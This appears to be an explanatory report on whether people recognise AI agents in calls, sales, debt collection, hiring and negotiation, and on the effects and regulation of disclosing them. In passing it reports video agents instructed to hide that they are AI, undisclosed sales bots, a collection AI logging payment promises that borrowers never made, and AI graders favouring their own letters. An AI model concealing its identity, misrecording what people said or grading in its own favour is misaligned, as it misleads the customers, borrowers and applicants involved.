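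Newer systems may remove some of these cues. Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* that OpenAI's earlier systems used a small model to guess when the user had finished speaking. Wrong guesses made the system interrupt the user or seem slow to answer. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time and doesn't need to make this guess. OpenAI also offers the model to companies that build voice agents, so customers who rely on awkward timing to recognize an AI may soon fail to recognize many of these agents.

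The listener can also ask whether the speaker is an AI, but the answer may not settle the matter, since the video agents were instructed to hide what they were. A question about something said earlier might help. In tests by Bastani and Modarressi, three commercial systems correctly answered between 38% and 70% of questions about a fact from the first 30 seconds of a conversation, even though they had received most of the conversation as text. But people also forget details, and the study did not measure how often.

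There seems to be no published experiment in which unsuspecting people take live phone calls from both humans and current voice agents and then try to identify which was which. Field studies of AI calls to customers, drivers and borrowers come closer to everyday conditions.

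## Do customers notice an AI seller, and what happens when they are told?

Field experiments have measured what customers do when an AI calls or writes to them, but most have not measured whether customers recognize that it is an AI. Researchers have to infer recognition from purchases, promises and hang-ups. The evidence is better on what happens when customers are told. The effects range from a drop of about four-fifths in purchases in an experiment with loan offers to no detectable loss of interest among truck drivers.

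### Loan offers by phone

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied calls much like the one from Dana. A financial services company phoned more than 6,200 customers and offered to renew their loans. Some customers, chosen at random, got a human caller, either proficient or inexperienced, and the others got a chatbot. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the beginning, after the conversation, after the purchase or not at all.

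The undisclosed bot sold as well as the proficient workers and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. This implies that the disclosed bot sold about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced worker (0.2 × 4).

Customers who heard the disclosure had shorter calls and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases remained after the researchers allowed for people who hung up or did not respond. It was smaller among customers with earlier experience of AI.

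Later disclosure also reduced sales less, partly because customers who are told only after buying cannot use the information when deciding.

Did customers recognize the undisclosed bot? In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo said that sales can fall by nearly 80% if a customer realizes a robot is on the line or hears so from the bot. The experiment directly supports only the claim about hearing it, because the researchers varied disclosure rather than recognition. The two are related, though, if customers who recognize a bot unaided react like customers who hear a disclosure. Suppose that knowing cuts the chance of a purchase by a fraction k, and that a share r of customers recognize the bot without help. Disclosure then cuts total purchases by:

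1 − (1 − k) / (1 − rk)

If knowing that the seller is a bot cuts a customer's purchases by 80%, disclosure lowers sales by 80% when nobody had recognized the bot, by 67% when half of the customers had, and by 29% when 90% had. The large drop in the experiment therefore suggests that many customers took the bot for a person. It doesn't prove that most did, because the drop would be the same if half had recognized the bot and knowing cut purchases by 89%.

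The calls also gave customers little chance to notice that they were talking to a bot, because the calls were highly structured and customers responded to the offer within about a minute. The bot was therefore more like a scripted caller than an AI agent that can adapt its pitch.

### Freight offers to truck drivers

YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, uses a voice chatbot to phone drivers and ask whether they still run a certain route and could take a load. The bot leaves the price for a later call. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of this call. In the plain version, the bot introduced itself as the dispatcher. The other five added an identity disclosure in the greeting, human-sounding interjections (such as "well" and "super"), filler words (such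 as "that, uh"), or a combination of these.

The table shows how each version changed the share of drivers who responded and the share who seemed willing to take the load, in percentage points compared with the plain call.

| Added to the plain call | Responded | Willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
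| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure lowered the share of drivers who responded to the call from about 85% to about 74%, a relative drop of 13%, but about as many drivers were willing to take the load. Among those who responded, drivers who had heard the disclosure were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be willing. The disclosure probably put off mainly drivers who would have refused the load anyway. These figures don't measure completed orders, because willing drivers still had to agree on a price.

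When the bot used interjections and fillers, disclosure lowered the response rate by about 5.5 percentage points instead of 11.1. Drivers responded to this disclosed call about as often as to the plain undisclosed one. The human-sounding speech therefore seems to do more than hide that the caller is a bot, since it also helped when the bot had just introduced itself as AI. Drivers may have found the bot more pleasant to talk to.

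The disclosure was rather vague, though. In Xu and colleagues' sample calls, the bot introduces itself as "an AI customer service" and then, one turn later, as the dispatcher. The Chinese term literally means "smart customer service", which a busy driver could take for the name of a department. A blunter sentence, such as "I am a computer program", might have put off more drivers.

*When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, similarly advises businesses to disclose the bot before the conversation and then give it a strong "social presence" with emojis, humor and personalization. A business that follows this advice is honest about the bot's identity, but the rest of the conversation encourages customers to respond to the bot as if it were a person.

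### Calls to late borrowers

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese consumer lender that uses AI and human callers to collect late payments. It compares the two kinds of caller but does not vary what borrowers were told about the caller's identity. In the paper's outline of the AI's script, the call opens with a greeting and a check of the borrower's name, then moves to the amount overdue, without disclosing the caller's identity. The researchers describe the synthetic voice as "easily recognized as not human", so most borrowers probably noticed, but the paper gives no measured recognition rate.

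The lender ran the main experiment on borrowers who were late for the second time and owed more than 300 yuan (about $42) in principal. Each month it picked a tenth of these cases at random. Humans handled half of the selected cases throughout. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over.

The researchers looked closely at the first call that each borrower answered on the second day:

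- AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, and human calls lasted 47.
- About 44% of borrowers promised the AI that they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human.
- Borrowers who promised an AI were 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human.
- Borrowers were about as likely to hang up within 10 seconds on a human as on an AI.

The gap in kept promises is larger than it looks, because the AI counted only promises to pay the same day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. However, the AI also recorded some promises that borrowers never made. When a research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise, only 84 contained one. Such errors probably explain only two or three points of the 20-point gap, since borrowers with a recorded promise to an AI were 13 points more likely to pay that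 day than those without one.

If borrowers did recognize the voice as an AI, they still stayed on the line in the first seconds about as often as they did with human callers. But they made fewer commitments and took them less seriously.

By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. The gap shrank to two points by the tenth day, after humans had taken over, but 0.7 points remained a year later. Borrowers whose first calls came from an AI were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment. Borrowers first called by an inexperienced human, or by a human on a weekend, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days. Choi and colleagues caution that even these human calls worked much better than the AI's, so a human as ineffective as the AI might have had the same lasting effect.

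The experiment cannot separate two plausible explanations for the AI's results. One is that borrowers knew they were talking to a machine. People may not feel bound by a promise to a machine, and may be less embarrassed to tell it they won't pay. The other is that the AI was a poor collector. It sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and ended the call when none fitted. One round of upgrades, which mainly improved its understanding of speech, raised collections over the first five days by three points, a quarter of the gap with human callers. Human callers also phoned 29% more often on the second day. A further experiment could separate the explanations by having a person read the AI's script, or by giving the AI a voice that borrowers would take for human.

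A survey experiment gives some support to the first explanation. Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026), in *AI in Debt Collection*, had 3,514 Europeans read a script of a call in which either a human or an AI agreed on an installment plan with a debtor. On a five-point scale, readers rated the AI call as less stigmatizing (2.09 against 2.40) and slightly less fair (4.24 against 4.33). They trusted the information in both calls equally. These readers owed nothing, the two scripts differed in pauses and waiting times, and two of the three researchers work for a debt collection company. Still, the result fits what the Chinese lender saw. Debtors who feel less judged are probably more comfortable on the phone and feel less pressure to pay.

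The lender's AI dates from 2021 to 2023. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes how voice agents built on large language models are now moving into debt collection. These agents should handle complicated conversations better, which would close part of the gap. But better conversation alone may not close the rest if borrowers feel less bound by promises to machines.

### A sales agent that identifies itself as AI

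In the most recent large trial, every AI agent opened with the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites selling things like furniture, hotel stays and language courses. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned visitors to no agent, a chat agent called Javo, or an agent built on GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. On 20 sites with live-chat staff, some visitors got a human instead.

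On the 85 sites that took orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Only about 8% of visitors wrote to it. On the staffed sites, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought, booked or became a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Customers rated Javo 4.42 out of 5 and staff 4.43. Returns, cancellations and complaints did not rise.

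A disclosed AI agent can therefore sell about as well as ordinary chat staff. But the trial had no undisclosed agent for comparison, so we don't know whether Javo would have sold more without the disclosure in its opening line. The comparison with staff also covers only visitors who chose to chat after seeing whether the chat offered an AI or a named employee. People who dislike AI could ignore Javo and keep shopping, but the loan customers did not have that option once they had picked up the phone.

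Another result raises questions about the numbers. Javo brought in 16.9% more revenue per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent. Together, these figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%:

1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94

Both agents made the same disclosure, so disclosure cannot explain the difference between them. If the figures are right, the way an agent sells matters a great deal. But it is odd that a chat agent would cost a shop 6% of its revenue when 92% of visitors never wrote to it. Tannenbaum also runs the company that sells Javo, so a trial by someone else would be more convincing.

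An earlier experiment makes the 10% gain more believable. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before a purchase on a large international retail platform. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3% compared with an automatic reply saying that no service was available. These customers had asked for help, and even an AI's answer is more useful to them than no answer. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of disclosure.

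### Why the cost of disclosure varies

Only the loan and freight experiments randomly varied disclosure, so only they measure its effect. The table lists them alongside the other field studies.

| Study | Who started the contact | What the AI wanted | Measured effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Company, by phone | A loan renewal during the call | Purchases fell by 79.7% or more |
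| Xu and colleagues | Platform, by phone | Interest in a load | Responses fell by 13%, willingness did not change |
| Choi and colleagues | Lender, by phone | Payment of a late debt | Not measured |
| Tannenbaum | Visitor, after a greeting in a chat window | A purchase, booking or sales lead | Not measured |
| Fang and colleagues | Customer, by chat | A purchase | Not measured |

The two experiments were published in 2019 and 2026, but both predate the AI agents that businesses use now. The freight platform had already adopted the human-sounding speech by the end of 2022, so the experiment with the drivers took place before then. The results therefore don't show that customers got used to AI between 2019 and 2026. Luo and colleagues' finding about customers with AI experience suggests that disclosure may hurt sales less today, when far more people use AI. No published experiment seems to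 have repeated the loan calls with a current voice agent.

The timing of the disclosure explains why it reduced purchases less in some of the loan calls than in others, but not why the loan and freight results differed. The large drop in loan purchases and the small drop in drivers' responses both followed a disclosure at the start of the call.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. The loan customers had to make a financial commitment on the phone, so doubts about the caller's knowledge were a good reason to refuse. The drivers only had to show interest in a load and could settle the price with someone else later. Drivers also depend on such calls for work, while few people wait for a call about renewing a loan. If the loan company had asked only whether it could send some papers, disclosure might have lost it far fewer customers.

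Customers' reactions to being told probably also depend on whether they invited the contact, although no experiment has tested this directly. Someone who opens a chat window wants an answer and can judge whether it is useful, while a person who gets an unexpected sales call is looking for a reason to end it, and learning that the caller is an AI gives them a good one.

Even within one type of call, small changes in delivery affect customers differently. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls for *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* and found no voice that worked best everywhere. The results depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the city and whether it was a weekend. The loss from disclosure probably varies in similar ways, so neither 80% nor 13% is a safe forecast for another business.

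The wording of a disclosure may also matter. In *Justification for AI Use*, Grabe and Lübke (2025) registered a field experiment with an AI agent that arranges appointments for a large technology company. They planned to test whether customers accept the agent more readily if it begins by explaining why the company uses AI. Telling customers that an agent is an AI does not tell them which products it has been instructed to promote. Experiments such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examine such instructions.

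### The incentive to conceal

A business that expects a drop like the one in the loan experiment has a strong financial reason to conceal its AI agent. Suppose that the agent sells to 2% of the people it contacts when it discloses what it is, and to 10% when it does not. Each sale brings a profit of $50. The gain from concealment, per contact, is:

(0.10 − 0.02) × $50 = $4

Suppose the law sets a penalty of $5,000 for each contact in which the business conceals the AI (real statutes set different amounts). If p is the probability that a concealed contact leads to a penalty, the expected penalty is p × $5,000. A business that cares only about profit will disclose if the expected penalty exceeds $4, which requires p to be above 0.0008, or one contact in 1,250.

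A penalty usually requires that a customer recognize the agent and complain, and that the regulator act on the complaint. Suppose that 30% of customers recognize the agent, about the hit rate in Yan and colleagues' text chats. One in 200 of those customers complains, and one complaint in ten leads to a penalty. The probability of a penalty per contact is then 0.30 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.00015, or 0.015%, less than a fifth of the 1 in 1,250 needed for deterrence. Over 100,000 contacts, the business would gain $400,000 from concealment and pay about $75,000 in penalties. Fewer customers complain when the agent is well disguised, so a regulator that relies on complaints will be weakest against the agents that are hardest to recognize.

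Regulators can also make test calls or demand recordings. These methods work better on AI agents because an agent usually follows the same instructions with everyone, so a single recording may expose a whole campaign. With 100,000 contacts, the total penalty could reach $500 million, but a company with $5 million in assets can pay at most $5 million. If concealment earns that company $400,000, its chance of being caught would have to exceed 8% ($400,000 / $5 million) before concealment lost money on average. Raising the penalty per contact would not change that threshold.

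The result also depends heavily on how much disclosure reduces sales and how much each sale earns. If disclosure cut sales by 13%, from 10% to 8.7% of contacts, concealment would gain only 65 cents per contact, and a chance of penalty above 0.013% would be enough to deter it. If disclosure cut sales to 2% of contacts and each sale earned $2,000, concealment would gain $160 per contact, and the chance of penalty would have to exceed 3.2% to deter it.

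A business can also use human sellers. In Tannenbaum's trial, a conversation cost $3.40 with a human and $0.06 with Javo. If a human seller also sold to 10% of contacts, the profits per contact in the original example would be as follows:

| Seller | Profit per contact if disclosure cuts sales to 2% | Profit per contact if disclosure cuts sales to 8.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI agent | $4.94 | $4.94 |
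| Human | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Disclosed AI agent | $0.94 | $4.29 |

If disclosure cuts sales to 2%, a business that obeys the law earns more by employing people than by using a disclosed agent. If disclosure cuts sales only to 8.7%, the agent is still far more profitable than a human, and the business loses little by disclosing it.

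## Do job applicants and employers know when AI is on the other side?

Job applicants seem to tolerate an AI interviewer more readily than the loan customers tolerated an AI seller. In a very large field experiment, about 5% of applicants refused to continue because the interviewer was an AI. Employers often know less than applicants do about whether AI is on the other side. Recruiters recognized AI-assisted cover letters no better than chance, and the main American laws on AI in hiring require only employers to disclose its use.

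### An AI interviewer that discloses itself

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an AI voice agent called Anna AI and 13,557 to a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

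The agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. At the start of the call, the agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a standardized test, and a recruiter used both to make the decision.

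Most of the company's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse. Instead, applicants did slightly better with the AI at every stage:

| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The last row shows a gain in retention because more applicants in the AI group received an offer and turned up for work. Of those who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

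The researchers attribute the extra offers to the consistency of the AI's interviews, which gave recruiters more useful information. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Human recruiters also cut about 25% of their interviews short because the applicant seemed not to meet a requirement, compared with 7% for the AI. Some applicants may have received an offer only because the AI did not end their interview early.

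The 5% refusal figure comes from interview transcripts and counts only applicants who said they did not want to talk to an AI. Others may have been put off without saying so. Applicants seemed distracted or uninterested in about 12% of the AI's interviews, compared with 7% of the human interviews, and 14% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unavailable, compared with 9% of the human ones. If the AI caused both differences, it put off about 15% of the applicants it reached, including the 5% who refused. Another 7% of its interviews failed for technical reasons.

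Every AI interviewer in the experiment disclosed that it was an AI, so the results can't show whether applicants would recognize one on their own or how disclosure affects them. They do show that an AI agent can disclose itself and still do the job about as well as a person, as the shopping agent Javo did. Applicants have a strong reason to stay on the line, because they could lose a job by hanging up. They also heard that a human would make the hiring decision, which may have offset any worry the disclosure caused. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

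### Why most applicants chose the AI

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, but they may have had reasons other than liking AI. The AI could hold the interview at any time, even right after the invitation. Applicants who were slow to choose also got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. That call probably persuaded some of them to pick the AI.

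When applicants came to a recruitment office, a recruiter asked them the question instead, and 69% still chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Convenience and the agent's call therefore cannot easily explain the whole result. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists two other possible reasons, a more standardized interview and a belief that the AI would be fairer. In a survey after the interviews, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. But only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, and the comparison rests on fewer than a hundred reports of discrimination.

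Applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored slightly lower on a language test than those who chose a human (3.14 against 3.37 on a six-point scale). An employer that knows an applicant's choice could therefore use it to infer something about their language ability, perhaps without the applicant expecting it.

### Do applicants answer differently?

Applicants interviewed by the AI asked fewer questions and used fewer short signals of attention, such as "uh-huh", than those interviewed by humans. In the human interviews, applicants who asked more questions or used more of these signals were less likely to get an offer. People may see little point in showing software that they are listening, or the agent's regular turn-taking may have left less room for such signals. Jabarian and Henkel's data cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone who talked to the AI had heard the disclosure.

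In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), 1,919 people judged hypothetical hiring procedures in which an AI decided alone, advised a human, or screened applicants before a human decided. Their intention to withdraw averaged 2.52 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. It was higher among people who doubted that the employer had a right to decide this way. Real applicants probably withdraw less often than these answers suggest, because withdrawing would mean giving up a chance at a job.

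About 75% of these participants said that an AI had evaluated them before, and another 13% were not sure. Applicants can easily be unsure when there is no live interview. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes how applicants increasingly submit answers through an online platform, where AI often assesses them. Without a conversation in which they could recognize an AI, these applicants learn about it only if the employer tells them.

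### Can recruiters recognize an AI-written application?

When an applicant sends a cover letter drafted by a chatbot, the recruiter is still dealing with a human but may be wrong about who wrote the letter. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested whether recruiters notice. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for real entry-level jobs, some with access to ChatGPT 3.5 and some without. The researchers then picked twelve letters, six of each kind, and hired 401 recruiters online to assess five letters each.

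One group of recruiters was told that some letters had been written with ChatGPT and had to identify them. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. By contrast, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey by the résumé-writing company TopResume in which a third of hiring managers said they could quickly detect AI résumés.

Twelve letters are a small sample, and the researchers chose the two sets to be equally good, so recruiters could not use quality as a clue. Most of the students with access to ChatGPT also mixed its text with their own ideas and requests. Recruiters might do better with letters that a chatbot wrote from a single instruction, but newer models probably write letters that are harder to recognize than ChatGPT 3.5's.

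Another group of recruiters was told exactly which letters were AI-assisted. They did not mark those letters down, but they rated the human letters higher than did recruiters who were told only that some letters were AI-assisted. The difference was largest for the best letters. Recruiters given this general warning also seemed less willing to interview the writers of the best human letters than recruiters who were told nothing about ChatGPT, although this drop was only marginally significant. A general warning about AI may therefore hurt people who write well without it, because recruiters can no longer be sure that the work is theirs.

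AI makes application letters less useful to recruiters, even when recruiters don't try to detect it. ChatGPT improved the weakest letters most, so they became more alike in quality. It reduced grammatical errors by 39% and improved openings and closings, but not applicants' explanations of their motivation, which mattered most to recruiters. Access to ChatGPT did not measurably raise the chance of an interview.

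Tailored letters may pay off more on a real job platform. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes cover letters to fit a job description. According to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), 64.6% of eligible users tried it, and it helped write 16.8% of all cover letters. Employers could not see who had used it. Access to the tool made letters better tailored to the job and may have brought applicants more replies. Using data from the same platform, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that a measure of tailoring predicted who got hired. Employers who took a tailored letter as a sign of effort would often have been mistaken, because the tool had done the tailoring.

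### Software that reads applications

Commercial detectors give employers little help in identifying AI use in résumés. *Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes* (2026) tested two detectors, Originality and Writer, on 420 résumés, a third written by people, a third by AI and a third by people with AI improvements. Originality classified 55.7% correctly and Writer 25.0%, compared with the third expected from guessing. Originality misclassified 69 of the 140 human résumés, so an employer that rejected everyone Originality flagged would lose about half of the applicants who wrote their own.

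A classifier built for these résumés reached 95.3%, but, like the one for group chats, it may do worse on text from other people and models.

Employers also use AI to rank applicants, and the ranking can depend on which AI wrote the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), eleven AI models wrote 5,500 cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of the models then scored them. Letters from certain models scored higher regardless of the candidate's quality. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it also gave higher marks to those it had helped write. An applicant could lose a place because of which AI wrote the letter and which AI scored it, and neither the applicant nor the employer would know.

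### Help during interviews, false faces and agents that apply

Many employers now trust cover letters less and give more weight to the interview, according to Kragh (2026), in *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications*. But an interview by phone or video leaves room for AI too, in ways that mislead the employer about different things:

- Live help: software listens to the recruiter's questions and shows the applicant answers to read out. The voice and face are real, so the recruiter has to notice pauses, a change of style or the sound of someone reading. People who listened to scam calls could not tell humans from machines when both read the same script, so a recruiter should not expect the words alone to reveal much.
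- Synthetic video: a person uses an artificial face or voice to pass as someone else. This is fraud by a human, and the recruiter is wrong about which person is applying. Checking identity documents and meeting the applicant would address it more directly than asking whether the applicant is an AI.
- Agents that apply: software finds vacancies, fills in the forms and sends applications without the applicant approving each one. This is the only one of the three in which the employer's counterparty is an AI agent.

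The cover letter experiments provide little evidence of how often employers recognize an agent that applies for someone. The agent's letter could be identical to one a person drafted with a chatbot and then checked. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether anyone had read the letter or wanted that particular job. An employer would have to look at other evidence, such as how quickly the forms were filled in, or ask the applicant about the vacancy.

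A fraudster could also use such an agent to send hundreds of applications under stolen names, and an employer could recognize the agent without learning that the names were stolen.

### What employers must tell applicants

American rules on AI in hiring mostly require notice that AI plays a part in a decision. This differs from telling applicants that they are talking to an AI, as Anna AI did at the start of a call. The table shows four laws as they stood in early December 2026.

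| Law | Whom the employer must tell | What it must disclose | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Candidates and employees it screens with an automated tool | Use of the tool, plus a public summary of a yearly bias audit | At least 10 business days ahead | In force since July 2023 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employees and applicants | Use of AI in an employment decision | Not set out in the law | In force since January 2026 |
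| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Applicants whose video interviews AI will analyze | Use of AI and how it works; the applicant must consent | Before the interview | Passed in 2019, in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Applicants and employees | Use of automated decision-making, and more detail after an adverse decision | Before use and after an adverse decision | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

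According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), New York City's law carries fines from $500 for a first violation up to $1,500. It covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace a human's judgment. An interviewer like Anna AI, which asks questions and leaves the assessment to a recruiter, might therefore fall outside the law.

An Illinois employer breaks the law if it fails to give notice that it uses AI, but the law does not specify the notice's content or form, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). In May 2026, the state's human rights department proposed rules that would have required employers to name the AI product and its vendor, the decision it influences, the data it collects and a contact person, according to Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws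 Proposed AI in Employment Rules* (2026). The department withdrew the rules on June 2, before the public hearing. Employers must still give notice, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the earlier requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). It applies when automated decision-making materially influences a major employment decision. Argento, Gordon and Wang's *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* reports that employers will also have to provide a human review process after an adverse decision and keep records for at least three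 years. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the office must adopt rules on the disclosures by January 1, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Telling applicants only that an employer uses AI gives them little information about how well it works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. A notice that the employer used AI would have been accurate but would not have warned anyone about that score.

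### Do employers comply?

Few employers visibly follow New York City's law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used automated hiring tools and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the legal definition. Outsiders cannot tell these cases from violations, which is a weakness of the law.

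Official enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the agency handled complaints. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

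As with concealed sales agents, a regulator that relies on complaints will miss many violations, because an applicant who receives no notice cannot tell whether the employer used no AI or used it illegally. A rejected applicant may see only a form letter, which gives fewer clues than a phone call, where a customer can listen for a synthetic voice.

### Must applicants disclose their AI?

None of the four laws requires applicants to disclose an AI agent or an AI-written letter, but employers can still ask about AI or forbid it in their application rules. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a university newsletter item on the Dutch experiments, mentions that a duty to disclose AI use in job applications is under discussion in the European Union. Of the recruiters in those experiments, 49% favored such a duty.

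A rule requiring applicants to disclose AI use would be hard to enforce. Recruiters rated good letters higher when they knew that a person had written them without AI, so applicants would gain by claiming this even if it was false. The recruiters knew because the researchers had controlled access to ChatGPT. An ordinary employer would have only the applicant's word, unless it supervised the writing.

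## What changes in a negotiation when one side is known to be an AI?

People tend to offer less and cooperate less when they believe the other negotiator is an AI. Anyone who sends an AI agent to bargain may therefore lose money when the agent discloses that it is an AI, even if it bargains as well as a person would. Most of the evidence comes from online games for small sums, in which players choose moves or numbers and cannot talk. These games isolate the reaction to an AI well, but they leave out much of what happens when people haggle over a salary or a used car. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed on how closely negotiations with an AI resemble those between humans.

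### The cost of an AI label

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, analyzed how 2,234 people in the United States divided 12 points in groups of three. The game worked as follows:

1. Each player saw a label, "Human" or "AI", on each of the two opponents. Players did not see their own label.
2. Players moved around a grid in which each cell stood for one way to divide the 12 points. They could not send messages.
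3. A round ended when at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. A player who had not joined them got nothing.
4. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing after two minutes, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly.
5. The group played ten rounds with the same labels, and each player received a bonus from one round picked at random.

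Every player was a person, including those labeled AI. A real AI agent might bargain too slowly or give in too easily, and its earnings would reflect its skill as well as its label. The researchers assigned people to the labeled positions at random, and those labeled AI did not know about the label, so they had no reason to start out playing differently from anyone else. Any consistent gap in earnings must come from how the others reacted to the label. Most players seem to have believed the labels, since only 9.2% said afterwards that they had doubted them.

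The table covers the groups that contained both labels. The last two rows show what players offered when they faced one opponent of each kind.

| | To or by players labeled human | To or by players labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which they joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |
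| Points in first offers from players labeled human | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Points in first offers from players labeled AI | 3.23 | 2.58 |

Players labeled AI earned about 18% less. They were left out of more agreements, but 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. Even when all three players agreed, those labeled AI earned about 12 pence less. Checking only whether AI agents are included in deals would therefore miss most of their disadvantage. By contrast, in earlier experiments with the same game, women earned less than men mostly because others left them out.

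Labeling one of the three players as an AI mostly shifted earnings from that player to the other two. Players in these groups earned £0.81 on average, the same as in groups where everyone was labeled human, but the player labeled AI earned £0.66 while the two labeled human earned £0.88 each. The gap did not clearly narrow over ten rounds with the same players.

Half of the groups read that the AI players were autonomous agents. The others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, so that a low offer would cost a person money. The gap was £0.160 per round with autonomous agents and £0.148 with delegates. The difference is well within the margin of error, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small benefit from calling the AI a delegate. Participants also learned nothing about the person behind the agent. People might be more generous if they knew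 who would receive the money, and Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier bargaining research that suggests this.

The 18% figure is not a reliable guide to real prices, because the bonus could not exceed £3.06 and players had no way to explain an offer or object to one. The analysis also leaves out almost a third of the people who joined a group, mostly because they or another member of their group left early. The paper does not report whether players with one label left more often than players with the other.

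### Cooperation with a capable bot

In that game, one player's gain was largely another's loss. In many negotiations, both sides can also gain by cooperating, so a bias against AI can leave both worse off. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

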